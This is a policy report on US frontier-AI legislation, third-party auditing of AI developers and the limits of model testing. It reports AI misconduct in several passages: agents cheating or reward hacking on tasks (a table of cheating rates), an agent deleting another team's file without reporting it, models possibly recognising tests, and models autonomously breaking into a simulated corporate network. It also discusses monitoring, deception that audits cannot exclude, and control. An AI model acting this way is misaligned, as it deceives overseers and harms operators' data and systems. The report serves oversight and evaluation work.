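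Government testing is also limited by how many models the government can test. In June, OpenAI proposed mandatory federal evaluation with a deadline after which a developer could release its model even if the evaluation was unfinished. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such a requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, can keep pace with releases. If the center had too few testers, a developer would just wait for the deadline to pass. The same shortage would delay every release if there were no deadline.

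The regulator in the July FRONTIER Act might have struggled as well. It would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, write the licensing rules for verifiers, and define which changes to a model are large enough to matter. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this official in a single line of its definitions.

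Anthropic's June framework begins with the developer's own tests. Within six months of enactment, the developer would also have to engage at least one outside evaluator and give it the unredacted risk report and access to the most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review, which could disagree with the company. Anthropic recognised that there is not yet a mature body of such evaluators. It also expected companies to seek out the most lenient ones, and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random, particularly in high-stakes cases.

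Those precautions are missing from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits, which is much the same problem Anthropic had warned of four months earlier.

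### When a blocking power is weaker than none

The October draft drew even stronger criticism for the way it would let the government stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

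The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin therefore thinks it would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model. On this argument, a narrow federal power can be worse than none if it replaces broader existing powers.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a court involved. When the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, there was no published safety standard that Anthropic could show it had met. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that the company worries more about rules being enforced against itself than about whether government can enforce rules against everyone. Any developer could reasonably have drawn the same lesson. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the draft's language on state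 law was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints.

Anthropic's own June framework had offered a better compromise. It also included the option of requiring the agency to go to court, but with a fast track or temporary orders for imminent dangers. The agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could not act on its own opinion of the risk. The evaluator's finding would be grounds for action, whereas under the October draft the department would have to build a separate case.

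The July FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary a narrow power that could still be used quickly. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary determination that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. The government could therefore act first and defend its decision afterwards, which matters a great deal when copies of a model are spreading or an attack is under way.

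Under FRONTIER, verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could agree about the danger but disagree about the benefits, and a very useful model could pass with a higher risk than a mediocre one could. If a model fails this test but poses no *imminent* danger, the summary from Trahan's office includes no order to stop it. Hashim and colleagues also find no binding federal safety standards in the revised bill, and call it the least prescriptive of the three.

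FRONTIER's emergency order would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lawmakers may have hoped to prevent a repeat of what happened in June. An administration that wanted to avoid the hearing could still use export controls again by describing its concern as foreign access to technology.

The critics seem right about Anthropic's October draft, but their argument doesn't apply to every limited power. Whether it applies depends on which existing powers the new one replaces, how quickly officials can use it, and whether an evaluator's warning has any legal effect.

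### Licensing, delay and open models

Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime that would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) similarly calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". Microsoft wants the results to inform which models may proceed and with what safeguards. It also wants Congress to create the authority for stricter limits in advance. These would begin with demands for more information and testing, and could end with restrictions on computing power or stronger public control.

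The SAFE AI Act would do more than require a decision on each release. The government, rather than developers, would set the safety standards that models must meet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

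People who oppose approval before release often argue that it keeps new tools from defenders. A model that finds flaws in hospital software is as useful for repairing them as for exploiting them, and attackers may already have a comparable one while a regulator deliberates. Even a short delay can matter. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 lasted twelve days, according to the Center for American Progress.

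The usual reply to concerns about delay is that defenders can have the model while the public waits, as Anthropic arranged with Claude Mythos Preview. Microsoft wants governments and industry to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to strengthen the systems that attackers might target and to give more defenders AI tools. A delay can therefore help defenders who have early access, but few utilities and hospitals had it at first. A licensing law that forbade all use before approval would have stopped even that early access, and the SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use could keep a developer's own engineers from using a new model to find flaws. These problems are a better argument for writing early access for defenders, including small utilities, into the law than for having no approval requirement at all.

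Open models are harder to fit into a licensing regime. A 2025 bill would have barred companies from deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme. The penalty would have been at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* predicted would deter even the largest companies. Developers of open models fear that such rules would end their way of working.

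In principle, a regulator can approve an open model like any other, but it has to test the model differently. If customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, evaluators can count the filters and monitoring on those servers as part of its safety. People who download a model can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring, so evaluators have to judge what it could do without either. The same model could therefore pass as an online service but fail as a download. Licensing might well stop most open releases of the most capable models, while weaker open models could still be released.

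Supporters of licensing can reply that open models are where approval before release is most needed, because nobody can enforce a decision made after release. Anthropic's framework would let an agency restrict access to a model already in use, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded.

Open models can help both infrastructure operators and the people who attack them. A utility can run an open model on its own machines, without sending grid data elsewhere, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or the developer's servers fail. If American law discouraged open releases, the utility might turn to a Chinese model that no American regulator had approved. A law that restricted only American developers would take away some of these benefits without keeping powerful open models from attackers.

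### The fight over state laws

Much of the argument in Congress has been about who should regulate AI rather than about tests. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

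Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but said that as written, its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

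In July, the sponsors introduced the part on frontier oversight as the separate FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, on LessWrong, describes the seven weeks this took as remarkably fast. The new bill would override fewer state laws. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, a restriction aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children. They could also regulate companies that use AI, so a state utility commission could still decide how a grid company may use a model in its control room.

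Supporters want one national standard. Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, welcomed uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. State rules differ little so far, since New York and Illinois largely followed California, though fifty different audits would be expensive for developers.

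Senators were discussing a similar trade in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Under the duty, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

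By December, all three main bills preserved stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". OpenAI now supports what it calls reverse federalism, in which states build a common standard for Congress to adopt later. It backed four California bills, two of which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. Anthropic's framework opposed preemption unless the federal regime at least matched the framework's strongest measures. Its October draft would have overridden state laws without meeting that condition.

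This shift makes a weak federal law less risky, because states could add to it. That matters most if the law contains mistakes or quickly becomes outdated. Under Anthropic's draft, only Congress could have strengthened the rules, and it has not passed any yet.

### What an operator would learn from the tests

The July FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes some deadly accidents. Suppose an AI assistant in a grid control room recommends the wrong switching, a member of staff follows the advice, and 60 people die in the resulting blackout. The death toll exceeds the bill's threshold, but the definition also requires that the model helps someone build or release a weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. In this case, the model tried to do what its user asked but gave bad advice. The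 accident would probably not count as a "critical safety incident" either, so the bill would not require the developer to report it.

Anthropic's framework has the same gap. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's and limits testing to four kinds of risk. None of the four covers a model that invents a procedure, misreads a patient's record or gives a bank bad advice about a loan. Events have pushed lawmakers to focus even more on loss of control of AI models. After an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

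Microsoft's proposal comes closest to addressing the operator's problem. The company wants governments to set standards for robustness as well as safety, and it gives responsibilities to the companies that build AI products and those that use them. It says each AI agent should have an accountable owner and only the permissions its task requires. It also says high-consequence systems should have a tested external brake that can pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity. A utility could use such a brake to stop an agent that tried to open a breaker without permission, but the brake would not catch bad advice that the agent was permitted to give.

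There are decent reasons to leave reliability out of a federal test. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so a regulator would have to test it for thousands of jobs. A bank has a strong incentive to find out whether its fraud assistant works, and it has the cases to test it on. But the bank cannot test whether the same model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on others if it did. Governments should probably start with the dangers that customers can't deal with themselves.

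Operators would then need to understand how little a federal approval covers. An approval under the MONITOR Act could be justified even if the model got one drug dose in fifty wrong. A hospital would therefore be making a serious mistake if it read the approval like an aircraft's certificate, even though Amodei has compared model testing with the certification of aircraft.

The proposed rules would still give operators some useful information. Public reports on new models would describe their capabilities and limits, and security audits would make it less likely that someone steals or tampers with a model a utility depends on. But much of the most relevant information would go to government officials, so a hospital might hear about a dangerous fault in its model only if someone chose to pass on the warning. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would report incidents to a government agency,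 which would share the reports with other agencies and national laboratories, and the reports would be exempt from public-records laws. Under the July FRONTIER Act, incident reports would go to the Commerce Department and to state attorneys general who asked for them.

An emergency order could also cut off a model that an operator relies on, much as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June. The July FRONTIER Act would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent, but the summary mentions no notice to customers. A hospital could lose its records assistant for 45 days, and then another 90. Congress could require the government to warn essential services and give them time to switch, but the delay would be hard to justify if the model was already attacking other systems.

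## How would an audit of a frontier developer work?

The six companies that signed the White House accord must each hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and two of the three main bills in Congress would also rely on private examiners. These examiners have no settled procedure, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes one in some detail. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which stand to gain work from compulsory audits. The paper covers companies whose closed models are no more than a year behind the best, and only part of the scheme suits open models.

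### Settling what to check

An audit needs a checkable claim. Suppose a developer says that automated monitors watch everything its AI agents do inside the company and that a person looks at each alert within a day. Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to find out whether this is true and whether such monitoring is good enough by the standards of the developer's own safety policy, the law and industry best practice.

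Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. She worries that the talk of auditing is premature. Her objection is strong against an auditor who promises to certify that a model is under control, but weaker against one who checks whether the monitors cover every agent, because an auditor can establish that even while the science is immature.

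Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Unintended behaviour includes ordinary unreliability, such as giving false medical information. The bills in Congress mostly leave out such unreliability. The audit would cover only the developer, but they argue that an audit of a company that builds on the developer's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too.

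### Agreeing access

Developers have usually given evaluators access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, to make those terms visible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes it as a checklist evaluators can use to show they had a baseline of independence, access and transparency.

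AEF-1 sets conditions for the evaluator's work, so a developer cannot "pass" it. It covers access to AI systems, data and documents, but doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. An evaluator could therefore meet AEF-1 without speaking to the person responsible for reading alerts.

Brundage and colleagues ask for much more in a demanding audit, including access to the model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, board papers and staff interviews. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, so it would matter a good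 deal who chose and configured the system.

### Documents, staff, systems and models

To check the monitoring claim, an auditor would probably start with the alert logs, if the developer has kept them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, find that AI developers often treat documentation as slow and optional because their industry moves so fast. Without the logs, the developer can't show that anyone read the alerts, even if someone did.

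Auditors can find many problems by reading a developer's documents closely. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and cited a survey of its own staff. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

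Interviews can show how a procedure works on an ordinary day, but engineers may now not understand the code they approved. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that an auditor pick an important piece of research and require the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they couldn't, work that depended on it would stop until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no company that has adopted such a rule.

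The auditor should also test the controls. To check the monitoring claim, for example, the auditor could instruct an agent to sabotage an experiment and see whether anyone notices. Testing only the finished model would miss failures in these controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a final version could not have caught the incident involving Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it sells them, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

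Evaluators can also use their own measurements. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, it used its own estimate of how long a task the model could complete and early results from tests it had not released. How much to trust such tests is a large, separate question.

### Judging, publishing, following up

After collecting the evidence, the auditor has to say what it supports and how strongly. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The board and executives would get the full report, regulators would get it in some cases, and everyone else might get a redacted version.

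The report should also list the assumptions behind each finding, and a finding should lapse when one of its assumptions fails. If the developer moved its agents to a new computer system that the monitors didn't cover, last month's favorable finding on monitoring would no longer apply.

If the auditor isn't careful, a follow-up review can obscure what the first one found. After METR criticised the February report, Anthropic prepared changes, and METR wrote an updated review to match. METR published both reviews and recommended the original, which shows what Anthropic had first thought good enough. A private auditor like METR can report problems but can't order a developer to fix them, so someone else, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, has to impose consequences for a bad report.

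### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same verdict after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade the audit rather than the developer, so a reckless company could undergo a thorough audit and fail it.

At AAL-1, which gives limited assurance, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They might find that a model's safeguards are easy to break, but they would have to rely largely on the company's own description of its internal monitoring. The paper describes this level as the best existing practice as of January 2026 and recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.

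AAL-2 requires an audit of at least several months, in which auditors can interview staff and see non-public information about the company's systems, security and management. They could find out that half the alerts went unread, and could rule out many honest mistakes in the company's account. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust and verify more themselves. Only at AAL-4 could they rule out deception serious enough to change the result. To verify the monitoring claim, they would need to establish that no agents were running on computers the company had left out of its records. Logs and interviews can't establish this, because a company intent on deceiving its auditor would tailor both to mislead. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and the paper calls on governments,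 philanthropists and developers to fund research that might make them feasible.

Any audit that a developer commissions this winter will therefore rely on the developer being broadly honest. That assumption may be fair for most companies most of the time, but it is weakest when a company has found something alarming and has a product to launch.

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its review of that part of the report on 20 October.

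Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment in eight numbered, unusually explicit claims. They include that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that known misalignment would do little harm, and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

One of the eight claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through all of its behaviour and is unknown to the company. Taken alone, two of the four supporting arguments justify only "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, provided that they don't all fail for the same reason. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company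 believes.

For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Such a review covers little beyond the document stage of an audit. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto all of it, but did neither. After the company's comments, METR changed some wording and methodology but none of its conclusions.

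The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

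These caveats make METR's agreement that the risk is low much less reassuring. If Anthropic's methods might have missed a higher risk, finding a low one is poor evidence. The reviewers' main reason for agreeing also won't hold for long, because each new model is more capable than the last. And outsiders can't check the point about monitoring, since they haven't seen the examples.

### Evaluators inside the companies

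Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. Six METR staff now work in its offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but has given up the veto it held over the October review. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

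On 5 November METR published two assessments based on much deeper access than the October review. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

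Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The October reviewers saw little and had nothing redacted, while the November reviewers saw a great deal but had to withhold most of their best evidence. A statement that nothing was redacted is therefore a bad measure of openness, since a company has little reason to censor reviewers who have seen little. Deeper access probably improves the conclusions, but it also makes the public more dependent on METR's word.

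OpenAI's version is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo has the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

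Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms for an audit. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, which are the reasoning that models write out before they answer, as well as selected alignment tests, transcripts of earlier runs and safety-case documents. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under.

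| Arrangement | People and time | What they can examine | What they can publish | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Three reviewers | The internal risk report | Their review, which appeared without redactions | Veto and redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and non-public information, much as employees can | Their conclusions | Redactions, but no veto |
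| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | Six people, four months | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Reports, including the limits of their access | Scope, redactions, requests for delay |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and documents | A report on released models only | Choice of staff (by approval), further access, redactions, requests for delay |

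In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's promise.

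The worst of Transluce's terms bans it from publishing results about internal-only models. If Apollo Research is right that some of the gravest risks arise before release, Transluce could find what the public most needs to know and be unable to publish it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see the finding, because it receives the full report. This protects against managers hiding bad news, unless the board agrees with them.

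### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

A developer can get a lenient audit without bribing anyone. It can ask three evaluators how they would test its monitoring and what they would count as a failure, then hire the one with the least demanding answers. The other two learn that being strict loses them work.

The random assignment suggested in Anthropic's June framework would stop developers from shopping for a favourable evaluator, but it requires several competent evaluators for each kind of risk. SecureBio, for example, specialises in biological risks and would be a poor choice to audit a company's computer security. Some specialities might have only one or two qualified evaluators.

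Random assignment also leaves the developer paying the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits. Under pooled funding, for example, every developer would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire the auditors. An auditor would then not lose a client by giving a harsh verdict. The fund would need managers whom the developers could not appoint or dismiss, and Congress would probably have to make the payments compulsory, because otherwise an unhappy company could stop contributing.

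Licensing would add a penalty for lax auditing. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2026 that governments license private regulators and require AI developers to have one verify their compliance. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are similar. A regulator that passed every developer could lose its licence, and with it all its clients. But to recognise lax work, the government would need some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private sector. Brundage and colleagues would give that job to a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees America's financial auditors, and the government would approve the nonprofit's standards.

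An auditor can depend on a developer for more than money. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI apart from computing power, equipment and desks, but it can see only what OpenAI lets it see. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and the two are socially too close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

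METR has repeatedly and publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the charge that it is tame. Still, in all three reviews of the company's risk reports discussed here, it agreed that the risk was low or very low. That may well be because the risk was low, but nobody has yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees. Gyges is right that revocable access is a problem. A legal right of access would fix it, but random assignment or pooled funding would not.

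Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include them. Such moves are common. Three people who worked on Ziosi and others' Carnegie Endowment report on California's law have since moved, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, and one to the state office that receives developers' incident reports. Cooling-off periods would make it harder for an evaluator to go easy on a future employer, but they would also keep experienced people out of a field that has few of them.

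### How many evaluators are there?

Nobody seems to have published a count of qualified auditors. Counting them would be hard because "qualified" has no agreed meaning until somebody accredits auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation, and suggest tiers of certification and endorsements for particular specialities.

Some of the same evaluators work with several developers, though. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An evaluator that sees several companies can compare them and share good ideas between them, but it can also miss the same problems at each one. If it lost its reputation, they would all lose an auditor at once.

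Apollo's team of six will study one kind of misbehaviour at one company. If each of the four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues list needed a team that size, auditing one developer would take about 24 people, and auditing the accord's six signatories would take about 144. That would be a small department at an accounting firm, but these auditors would have to understand how frontier models fail, and the developers are trying to hire the same people.

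## What can tests of a general-purpose model show?

Auditors of a frontier developer will have to judge its tests, which measure different things. Capability tests measure what a model can do when a competent person tries to use it to cause harm. Behaviour tests measure what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Reliability tests measure how often it fails at the tasks it is given.

For the control-room assistant, a capability test might measure whether the underlying model could break into the grid company's network. A behaviour test might check whether the assistant alters logs after making a mistake, and a reliability test would count how often it recommends opening the wrong breaker. The results have little to do with each other. For example, a model may give good or bad advice about breakers regardless of how well it can hack.

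### Capability tests give a lower bound

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network, it can break into networks of that kind, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't. The testers may have given it too little time, poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have refused to try. Evaluators call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a failed run is poor evidence of what the model could do with more elicitation.

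The amount of computing power an agent can use makes a large difference by itself to test results. Evaluators normally cap it for each task, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the caps changed the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve, and how fast the most capable models seemed to be improving, according to AISI's summary of the work. Results also depend on chance. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but AISI reports that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who ran only two attempts would have had about an even chance of seeing both fail.

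Attackers have more time than testers. AISI had access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in November, but criminals can spend months learning to use a model after it comes out.

AISI still got a remarkable result in those four days. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into without human help. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted weak route for the model to find.

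GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network on all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all 11 attempts that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the headlines about five hours and $50 describe the best run.

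The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, so the result doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection by a team or keep their access once defenders tried to remove them. The network also had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search through. A set-up error by AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

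AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which is right for this range because a test that a model passes every time can't measure how much more it could do. But the range had no defenders and gave the model a head start, so the model could do worse in an outside attack on a company that is watching its network. AISI had also switched off the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version, so an ordinary customer should find such an attack harder.

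Despite its name, Zero Energy does not simulate a power company's operational technology, the computers that control turbines and breakers. The result is a serious warning about a utility's office network, especially at hours when nobody is watching it, but much weaker evidence about the control equipment.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret than the Astra models' successes. AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more computing or different instructions. A model that fails a moderate task may also still manage a more dangerous one, because human ideas of difficulty evidently fit these models badly. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware by Irregular, a security firm. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none of those labelled elite.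 GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on hard challenges than on medium ones.

When tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, a cautious developer can ask whether it can rule out a danger. OpenAI did so before it released GPT-6 Astra. It rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating, so it strengthened its safeguards before it was certain. AISI's results later supported the rating.

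Capability scores can also be too high, because a model may pass by cheating. A score is therefore a lower bound on a skill only if someone has checked that the model used that skill. In July 2026 the security company Dreadnode gave 22 frontier models 23 cybersecurity tasks and reviewed every run individually. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that under ordinary instructions the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% without cheating.

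### Behaviour tests

Operators would want to know whether an agent cheats. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the scoring of a task without doing the task properly. In one test scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The same behaviour in a hospital's archive could delete records that staff still need.

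The example comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of test results that the security startup Gray Swan launched in early December. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Some of the rates below come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

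| Model | Developer | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

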